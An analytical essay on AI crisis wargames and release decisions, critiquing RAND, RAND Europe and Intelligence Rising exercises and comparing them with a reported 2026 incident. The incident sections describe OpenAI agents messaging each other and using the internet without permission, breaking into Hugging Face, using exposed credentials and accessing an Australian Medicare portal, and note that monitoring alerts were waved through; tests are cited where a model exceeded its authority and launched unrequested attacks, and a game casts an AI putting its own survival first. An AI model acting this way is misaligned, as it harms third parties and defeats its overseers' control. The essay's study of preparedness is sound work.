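Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials. Eleven of them made up the entire fourth run, and the other 6 were among the 39 players in the first three. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts, and none had ever been a principal, meaning a senior official who sits on the committee. When Smith and colleagues report what players did "in all exercises", they therefore combine a group made up entirely of current or former officials with one that had very little government experience.

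### Conclusions that survive

In every run, the advice depended on who the players thought had attacked. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare for trouble around Taiwan, but after an attack by AI agents they would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once, which is a good reason to invest in identifying the attacker quickly. Readers can check this reasoning for themselves, whoever the players were. Players also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

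Smith and colleagues write that attribution "emerged" as a key need, which overstates what the players discovered. The scenario withheld the attacker's identity and the organisers invited the players to discuss it, so almost any group would have done so. Even if nobody had prompted the point, its coming up in all four runs would be consistent with as few as about 40% of such groups raising it.

The warning about a gap in shutdown planning also still holds. Players in all four runs wanted to switch off only the most endangered systems, but they did not know which systems those were or whether the government could organise a selective shutdown. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The officials in the fourth run had the same difficulty, so analysts' inexperience with government does not fully explain it.

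However, RAND does not list Homeland Security among the departments from which it invited participants. Someone at CISA, which is part of that department, may have known about plans that the players didn't. The sensible next step is to ask CISA which systems it could shut down selectively, and through which companies. If CISA can't answer, the exercise will have identified a real gap.

A concern raised by a single group may be just as useful, because planners can look into it. Players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks that officials needed to coordinate a response. In another discussion, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for recovery.

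### Conclusions that do not survive

The four runs are very weak evidence of how a real National Security Council would decide. Only 7 of the 50 players were current or former principals, and none had the support of a real department or a week to think between turns. They had about an hour for each turn, including the briefing, and considered options that RAND had written. RAND's Rich Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", and the reports are best judged by that aim.

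Because RAND had scripted the second turn, the players' decisions had no effect on the crisis. Players in that turn thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this was because the agents had spread so far in the scenario. The designers had chosen the extent of the spread, so the players' pessimism is mostly a consequence of the script. The script also identifies the culprit within a week, so the exercise can't be used to estimate how long attribution would really take.

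Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion, but they do not list the changes. If they wrote a clearer shutdown option after the first run, for example, the later groups' interest in shutdowns would partly result from the first group's.

RAND analysts then chose the "key issues" from the notes. Notetakers had recorded both what players asked for and what the discussion implied would be useful, so the final list may include items that no player requested. A second list, compiled separately by another analyst from the same notes, would have shown how much the choice of issues depends on who makes it. The report names two reviewers, both RAND colleagues.

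RAND funded the work from its own income and from gifts, including donations from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both longtime supporters of work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. Any such influence would probably be easiest to see in the choice of scenario, and the team writes that it chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI. That choice is reasonable for a preparedness exercise, but the scenario is not evidence that such a crisis is likely.

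Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might have the means to attribute the attack quickly. RAND could get stronger evidence from the next version by giving this ability to half of the groups, chosen at random, and measuring how much quick attribution changes their advice. It would need about 84 groups to detect a change from 30% to 60% in the share recommending, for example, cooperation with China. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the centre behind the series has run hundreds of these simulations. Girven counted 52 runs in about a year, but these were spread over nine scenarios, with fewer than six runs each on average. RAND could run the larger experiment if it used one scenario for longer.

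### More runs and more senior players

Viral Uplift had ten runs, which raises the lower bound for a unanimous result to about 69%, but more runs do not remove the scenario's effect on players' answers. Players named better biological surveillance and early warning as their most urgent need after hearing that an artificial virus had escaped and caused a pandemic. Groups given that scenario would probably want earlier warning, whether or not it is the best use of public money. Shenk and colleagues also report that players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. This disagreement is more informative because a government would face the same choice before any outbreak.

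The Two Moonshots players divided in a similar way. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI development or hinder China's. Players more concerned about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues trace much of the difference to beliefs about whether the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting lead. An analyst could treat this as a hypothesis about which evidence would change officials' minds. The six runs do not establish cause and effect, because players brought these beliefs with them rather than being randomly assigned them.

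One of the Societal Warfare findings goes beyond what a game can show. RAND reports that players found hostile messages worked because their targets already distrusted the government and AI companies. No members of the public took part, and nobody measured whether the messages persuaded anyone, so the finding is a belief the players held about public opinion. A survey or field experiment could test it much better. The notetakers did use a standard template in all seven games, which makes the runs easier to compare.

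Players matched their roles most closely in the European exercises, where every participant was a senior official playing a cabinet minister from their own country. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has funded and praised, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. This model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer can no longer solve the problem.

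Acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. This gave the players a reason to hesitate similar to one a real cabinet would have. Most of the RAND scenarios seem to lack such a reason. The players still risked no votes or money, so the exercise could show that they recognised the conflict of interest but not how strongly it would influence them in office.

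Shamir and colleagues report that the same issues dominated in all three countries. The officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of what its model could do. Even if we treat the countries as independent samples, three matching runs are consistent with these issues dominating in as few as about 29% of such exercises. The agreement is somewhat more persuasive than three runs in one capital would be, because the governments differ. But the groups shared a scenario and organisers, and the exercises were also meant to teach officials about AI risks. The organisers also supplied the list of issues, and their summary gives the number of dominant issues as six but lists seven.

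### The breach at Hugging Face

Shamir and colleagues published their findings on 1 July 2026, ten days before OpenAI's models began to break into Hugging Face's systems. The table takes its dates from OpenAI's technical report and from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew or decided |
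|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a security test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised a shared software service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
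| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it. OpenAI contacts Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, and realises that its own models carried out the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

This comparison is made in hindsight, and the evidence about OpenAI's conduct comes mostly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as the company's report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decision of 27 June and the disclosures after 16 July, which matter most for a comparison with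 the exercises.

### Who told whom

The European officials had complained that they knew only what the developer chose to tell them, which fits the events of July 2026 quite well. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but for four days after its announcement it could not name the attacker. The attacker was identified when OpenAI investigated its own systems and asked for help with the credentials. OpenAI then informed the public within a day.

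OpenAI chose when to release further details. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident. When executives at other AI companies pressed for a fuller account, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report appeared on 26 August, five weeks after the first announcement.

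Players in Shamir and colleagues' exercises had suggested using public funding and contracts to obtain information from developers. That might not have helped much here, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover such a model either. The players had identified the right problem, but their scenario involved a model already in public use.

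RAND's players had wanted a government capability to identify attackers quickly. In the actual incident, a fairly ordinary request from one company to another led to the identification. Better government analysis might have shortened the four days, but the incident better supports CISA's modest finding about knowing whom to call. RAND's players had also asked how officials could tell an accident from a deliberate attack. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

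OpenAI had taken part in CISA's first exercise, where its head of security said that security "benefits immensely from transparency". We cannot tell whether the exercise made the company quicker to disclose the breach, because no comparable company had the same incident without taking part.

### Who could stop the test

In RAND's and RAND Europe's scenarios, the players took the roles of top national government officials. But in 2026, on-call staff at a company made the most consequential decision. They saw an alert, linked it to a test that was supposed to involve hacking, and advised that the test could continue. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. Stopping the test might have prevented the break-in, though other tests could have led to the same result.

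The European players' lack of an agreed threshold has a counterpart at OpenAI, but the officials argued because they all knew that something serious was happening. At OpenAI, news of the warning signs did not reach everyone who needed it. The company writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or what the messages between agents meant. It also concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". An exercise that seats all the decision-makers around one table cannot reproduce this failure, because everyone hears the briefing at the same time.

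US state governments also took action, which the exercises had not emphasised. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Societal Warfare players had worried about coordination between states and the federal government, but their scenario was a campaign of disinformation and sabotage by China.

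### How soon anyone noticed

Robot Insurgency begins with 26 deaths, so its players never have to decide whether anything is wrong. In the real incident, about eight weeks passed between the first internal observation in late May and OpenAI's announcement. For most of that time, the important question was whether a strange event in a test deserved attention. Exercise Cygnus also started too late to cover this stage.

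An exercise arranged months ahead for people who are free to attend cannot show who would respond to an incident at a weekend. The alert of 27 June, the discovery of 5 July and the detection of 19 July all fell on weekends. OpenAI does not blame the timing for any delay, and it may have made no difference.

In a second case, OpenAI learned in August that its models had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. This case fits the European finding about dependence on developers better than the July breach does, because the victim of the July breach detected the intrusion itself.

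The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably never have known of the access if the company had not told them. The outlet is partisan and was repeating other coverage, so the remark deserves little weight until someone checks it against the transcript. The interval between August and 10 September alone raises the question of when a developer must notify a government, and none of the exercises measured how long a company would wait.

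The exercises look less predictive when the items that don't match are counted too. The Robot Insurgency report lists 21 issues, capabilities and playbooks, and five of them fit the Hugging Face breach fairly well: identifying the attacker, finding the agents' owner, telling whether the incident was accidental or deliberate, analysing AI models quickly and anticipating further attacks. About four would fit by chance, at the 20% rate used earlier for a list of 22 lessons. Most of the others, such as backup systems for food and finance or ways to deter hostile states, concern a far larger disaster, so the breach didn't test whether they were right.

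The scenario's writers anticipated an unusual kind of cyberattack, in which AI agents acted on their own and the victims could not tell who was responsible. A much smaller event of this kind took place about a year later. The writers deserve the credit for this, because the players were given the idea in their second briefing.

### Exercises inside the companies

More senior politicians have begun to take part in these exercises. In July 2026, members of Congress worked through Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in a simulated crisis over Taiwan, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026). They hold the offices in question, which removes one objection to using stand-ins, but they have no authority over an AI company's on-call staff.

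The companies can exercise that part of the response themselves. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed an Axios report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through scenarios in which an AI system damages banks, power supplies or telecommunications. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios. The report describes no results. One of the topics is how to educate Congress after a major incident. Practising this may help a company prepare for the political consequences, but it would not show whether its staff can recognise an incident in time.

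Once a month, OpenAI could send its on-call staff a simulated alert like the one of 27 June, without warning and mixed in with ordinary alerts, and record how long the alert takes to reach someone with the authority to stop a test. The staff would be doing their jobs under real conditions, so the results would need much less interpretation than the advice of a fictional cabinet. After a year, the company would have twelve response times, which an outside evaluator could compare with the records of any real incident.

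## Simulated AI races and release decisions

Exercises on AI incidents start when a model has already done harm or escaped control. By then a company has decided how fast to build the model, how much to test it and whether to release it, usually while racing rivals that were building their own. Researchers have studied such races mainly with games that simulate a decade or more in an afternoon. They have given much less attention to the decision to release a particular model, which a few people make over a few days.

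### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising usually has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, a session lasts about four hours and each turn represents two years. Most sessions cover ten to fourteen years, so players have less than fifty minutes per turn. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the team has spent a lot of time on shorter formats without success.

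Players begin each turn by negotiating. Each team then commits to two policy actions and divides its AI research capacity between projects, without knowing what the other teams have chosen. A policy action can be anything the players can describe. The American government might offer more visas to AI researchers, while the Chinese government might bribe employees of a Western company to reveal its research. Teams can keep both their policy actions and their research allocations secret. The facilitator also acts as referee and resolves all the moves together, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for military ("hard") power, diplomatic ("soft") power, cyber power and budget.

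Research follows a *technology tree*, a chart of which advances a team needs before it can attempt the next. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version in which a team rolled one die for each unit of AI talent assigned to a project. The designers later simplified the tree to two lanes with four levels. One lane covers AI that models language and the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. New technologies bring products and "concerns", harmful side effects that teams can use actions to reduce.

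The fourth level leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls a die to find out whether it is safe. The facilitator decides how earlier safety research affects the odds, and facilitators have done this in slightly different ways.

### Forty-three runs and three memories

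Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected lessons from 43 runs between September 2020 and July 2024, which totaled almost 200 hours of play. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually concerned about AI risk, with 20 to 60 players each. Existing groups arranged the other 38, usually with 8 to 12 players. Four of these groups came from AI companies, seven from think tanks or charities and seven from university courses. In at least ten runs, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen, more than half were training to do so.

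Few players had held the offices they played. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but knew much less about the chief executives of technology companies and the heads of AI laboratories, who decide on releases.

The findings come from the game's three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Gruetzemacher, who also designed it. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not run any sessions and led the effort to collect the findings. He gave each facilitator the forms they had filled in after past sessions. The facilitators separately answered three questions, about lessons for policymakers, recurring storylines and changes in their own views. They then met online, grouped their answers using virtual sticky notes, and discussed what to call each group.

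The facilitators sensibly wrote their first lists separately, but they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. They had filled in forms for only 17 of the 43 runs. For some of the others they had reports written for clients, and for the rest they relied on memory, sometimes of sessions almost four years earlier. A facilitator is more likely to remember a session that ended in nuclear war than one in which the teams bargained over research funds.

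The forms asked facilitators to rank the prominence of eleven themes, including espionage, military threats and agreements between states. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could have published a tally for those 17 runs, but they mostly write "in most games" or "in quite a few games", so readers cannot tell whether a pattern appeared in 25 runs or in 40. They acknowledge that they designed the game, ran it and wrote the article, and that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

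### What players chose and what the rules supplied

The article is more useful than many exercise reports because it presents most of its recurring patterns with the rules relevant to them. The table is based on these pairs and separates the effects of the players' choices from those of the exercise's design.

| Reported pattern | What the rules or facilitators supplied | What players chose |
|---|---|---|
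| Companies move faster than governments can regulate | Companies pull ahead unless governments act early, and each team has two policy actions per turn | Government teams mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared |
| Cyber theft and deception are common | Teams can act in secret, and a large lead in cyber power can win the game | Teams stole research and broke public promises |
| China takes over its companies more easily than the United States does | American teams must pass extra checks, such as one for opposition in Congress | Chinese government and company players planned together without being told to |
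| American elections upset agreements | An election takes place every two turns, and a die helps to decide it | Players decided how a new president would behave |
| Agreements to slow down break down | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will cheat | At least one party usually cheated |

The first pattern is the weakest evidence about real institutions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies would race ahead of passive governments, and they report that this happened in most runs. A government team also has only two policy actions for two years of fictional time, so if three new concerns appear in one turn, it must leave at least one unaddressed. Real ministries work on many problems at once. But the players chose to react to old problems instead of anticipating new ones, so this part of the finding deserves more attention.

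The safety dice affect the results in a similar way. When several teams deploy the most advanced AI in the last turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each team has an 80% chance of success, one deployment ends well 80% of the time, but three all succeed only about 51% of the time (0.8³). A race that several teams finish together therefore tends to end worse than a race with one winner, even if every player is equally careful. This may also be true in the real world, but it is an assumption the designers built into the game rather than a finding from play.

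Players' unprompted choices are better evidence, at least for claims about what is possible. In quite a few runs, players representing American companies agreed to build autonomous weapons in return for government resources. An analyst can check whether a real company would want what the government could offer, and whether its staff would accept the deal.

The finding most relevant to release decisions is that no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. In almost all the runs, the facilitator had explicitly asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. Many of the players already worried about AI risk, so one would expect them to be more cautious than average. If 40 independent teams had faced the choice and none had waited, the true frequency of waiting among such teams would be below about 9%. The actual number of teams is unknown,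 because some runs ended before anyone reached the fourth level.

However, the end of the game gives players a reason not to delay a release. A team that delays in the last turn may lose to a rival, whereas a real company could still release its model the next month. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that games often went better when teams paused development before the final level, so at least some players were willing to slow down while there were turns left. An organiser could test this explanation by rolling a hidden die after each turn to decide whether play continues. If teams then delayed more often, the fixed ending would explain part of the result.

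### China, the other party and the speed of progress

Players acting as the Chinese government usually prioritized safe AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the simulated China as at least as diligent as the United States. But most players came from Europe and North America. The facilitators noticed that many were more comfortable in Western roles, and that players who were confident in a role did not necessarily play it accurately. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The simulated Chinese government's caution is therefore better evidence of what Western players interested in AI think about China than of what the real Chinese government would do.

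The facilitators also became more accepting of a future in which China wins the race, provided that Western states keep their autonomy, after often seeing careful safety work in the game fail because a state that was behind started a conflict. This change of mind is a good example of the effect that Bartels warned about in students, and it is not evidence about China.

The designers set technological progress faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to feel that progress might surprise them. A shorter timeline also kept the politics familiar, since few people can convincingly play a president in 2080. The designers later considered the faster pace more accurate than their estimates. Even if they are right, a fast technology tree makes any government look slow, and the study includes no runs with a slower tree for comparison. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also left out the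 later runs with a "policy tree", a structured set of options for governing AI. Those runs might show whether governments do better when players don't have to invent every regulation themselves.

### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, has its own tabletop game. Public descriptions of the game give more detail about its format than its results. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls a session with about a dozen people and a facilitator from the project. One participant played the American president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third stood for everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round represented a few months. AI capabilities advanced at the pace of the forecast, in which AI surpasses the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

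Adler played the AI. A dice roll at the start determined its values, and his AI had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. The danger was therefore present before anyone had made a decision. A high share of sessions ending in an AI takeover would be weak evidence about the real risk unless the organisers also published the odds behind that roll. The game is better suited to studying what people do when they don't know what values an AI has.

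Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* reports that the group ran the exercise once without changes and then rewrote it for animal advocates. Another team can evidently run the game, which is a first step towards replication. To learn whether the results replicate, the two teams would have to record and compare the same outcomes.

Referees' rulings affect this game too. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay by a game designer, is mainly about The Endgame, a game for around 40 people. Players declare what their organisation does, and the game master decides what follows. A commenter on the essay who had played both games wishes the outcomes depended less on the game master's "quick ad-hoc calls". The same person learned about as much from 90 minutes of The Endgame as from more than six hours of the AI Futures game. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* proposes an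 online version that millions of people could play, with language models in the other roles. This would produce far more runs, but the results would also depend on how the models play presidents and chief executives.

Large games also tend to drop organisations that have little to do. The designer of The Endgame removed the European Union because its players had few moves. In early versions of Intelligence Rising, teams that neither built advanced AI nor directly governed it barely affected the outcome. Cutting such roles makes a game livelier, but regulators and outside evaluators may matter a great deal in the week before a release. A game without them can't show whether an unfavourable test report would have stopped a company from releasing a model.

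### Release decisions inside companies

Staff at AI companies have played some of these games. CSER says leading AI laboratories have used Intelligence Rising, and the study of 43 runs includes four with AI companies, though it does not report their results separately. OpenAI also holds internal preparedness exercises. None of these accounts describes a rehearsed release decision in enough detail for outsiders to assess it.

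The companies' written safety policies create a need for such rehearsals. A policy can require stronger safeguards for a model above a certain danger level, but people still have to decide whether the test results put a model above that level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list three policies (OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework) and see little progress towards a common standard.

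On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026). On 1 September it placed the model at that level and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026). Two days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow within days. An exercise could test whether another group of managers with the same evidence would have made the same decisions.

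### A worked design for a release panel

The following design is an illustration with invented figures. Five players form the release panel of an AI company whose new model can work alone on a customer's computer systems for several days. Four are managers, and the fifth is an outside evaluator who may advise but not vote. All five receive the same eight-page evidence file, which shows that the model exceeded its authority in 14 of 400 test tasks (3.5%), compared with 4 of 400 for its predecessor. The company's policy forbids general release of a model that "regularly" exceeds its authority, but it does not define "regularly".

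Each player also knows something that the others do not.

| Role | Private information |
|---|---|
| Chief executive, who has the final say | The board expects a release this quarter |
| Head of safety | Testers ran a third of the tasks on an earlier version of the model |
| Head of security | The monitoring system caught 12 of the 14 breaches, but needed nine hours for one of them |
| Head of product | Two large customers will leave if the release is more than a month late |
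| Outside evaluator | The company allowed five days for testing, and the evaluator had asked for fifteen |

In the 90-minute session, players spend fifteen minutes reading and privately writing down the decision they favour, an hour discussing the decision, and fifteen minutes writing up the panel's decision and reasons. They may release the model to everyone, release it only to approved customers, postpone the decision to a fixed date, cancel the release, or write in another option. The exercise ends when the panel has decided, so it needs no referee to say what the model does next.

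Only one paragraph of the file varies between panels. Half of the panels, chosen at random, read that a rival released a similar model nine days ago. The rest read that no rival has released one or is expected to do so this quarter. Both versions should be the same length and leave out whether the rival's model has caused harm. The preregistered main outcome is whether the panel approves general release.

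To detect a rise from 30% to 60%, the organisers would need the 42 groups per version calculated earlier, or 420 players. If 13 of 42 panels approved general release when there was no rival model, and 25 of 42 did so when there was one, the difference would be 29 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 20 points either way. The news about the rival would very probably have made panels more willing to release, but the effect could be anywhere from 8 to 49 points.

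Such a result would not show why the panels decided as they did. Some may fear losing customers. Others may make a safety argument, that withholding the model does little good once a similar one is on sale. The panels' written reasons would help distinguish the two. A later experiment could add a third version, in which the rival's model is on sale but cannot do the dangerous tasks. That would keep the commercial pressure and remove the safety argument.

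The private votes would show how much the meeting changes people's minds. In the Panalba role-plays, boards that met were less cautious than people who voted by letter. If the release panels showed a similar gap, a company could require written votes before its real meetings. The transcripts would also show how often private information reaches the whole panel. If the evaluator's short testing time came up in only 20 of the 84 sessions, a company could add a standard question about testing time to its release form, whatever the panels decided.

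The lack of commercial stakes is a particular problem for this experiment because it does not affect both versions equally. A rival's release matters partly because it costs the company money, and the players have no money to lose, so the experiment may underestimate the effect on a real company. If the rival made no difference in play, that would not show that real panels ignore their rivals. Players who think a chief executive should be ruthless could also overact, which would lead the experiment to overestimate the effect.

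Organisers can only partly imitate pressure from the board. After thirty minutes, they could send every panel the same scripted message asking the chief executive to explain any delay. But the fictional board cannot dismiss anyone, and the people playing the heads of safety and product don't have to work together the next morning. Real managers may also have discussed the release for weeks and settled most of it before the formal meeting. The exercise would show how people decide from a file in 90 minutes, which is closer to an emergency meeting than to a planned launch.

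### Replaying two decisions from September 2026

The experiment measures the effect of one paragraph, but it cannot show whether panels decide as real companies do. To test that, the organisers could use a disguised replay, following Green's procedure. Two decisions OpenAI made close together would suit this replay. It released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions, and later in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the second model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

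Using both decisions is much better than using one. If 14 of 20 panels shelved the disguised GPT-6.1 Astra and 14 of 20 also shelved the disguised GPT-6 Astra, the players would simply be cautious, and they would match one of the two decisions regardless of the evidence. Replaying only the GPT-6.1 Astra decision might then make the exercise look accurate. The replay would be informative if most panels released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Each panel should get only one case, since a panel that had just released one model might shelve the next for balance.

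Two cases from one company are still very few. Meta's delay of a model could be a third. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed it over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

A panel that picks "restricted release" might mean limiting who gets the model or limiting what it will do for them, so the form should have a separate question for each. *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes both kinds of restriction. Access began with a limited set of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

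*Writing the evidence files is the hardest part.* The public knows roughly what the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found, but not how often the model exceeded its authority, how serious the cases were or what the managers said to each other. A writer who knows that OpenAI shelved the model will be tempted to fill these gaps with alarming figures, and the panels will then reach the same decision because the evidence was written to fit it.

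Timing creates a similar difficulty for the first model. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack on outside targets that nobody had asked for, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). Leaving these results out of the players' file makes it incomplete if OpenAI's managers had already seen them, but including them gives the players an unfair advantage if the managers hadn't.

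The wider situation may have influenced the decision as much as the test results did. News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came within days of its announcement that it was pausing the training of its latest models, and state attorneys general were already asking the company for documents. Leaving this out of the file would omit a possible cause of the decision, but including it would let most people who follow AI recognise the company.

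Recognition is harder to prevent here than in Green's pay disputes, because the people best qualified to sit on a release panel are also the most likely to know the case. Organisers could recruit people who approve medicines or aircraft parts, who understand release decisions but may not follow AI news. They should ask all players afterwards whether the case seemed familiar, and report results separately for panels in which someone recognised it. These specialists would be less typical of an AI company's staff, though Green's results with students suggest that this matters less when the role sheets explain what each person wants.

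An AI company could avoid the disguise, the missing evidence and the hindsight by holding a *shadow panel*. Before a real release meeting, it would give five employees who have no part in the decision the same confidential file that the real panel receives. They would meet on the same day as the real panel and give their answer to an outside evaluator before the real panel announces its own. The shadow panel would not carry the responsibility, so the comparison would show how much the decision depends on who makes it and what they stand to lose. After ten releases, the evaluator could report how often the two panels had disagreed and which had been more cautious, without publishing anything from the files.
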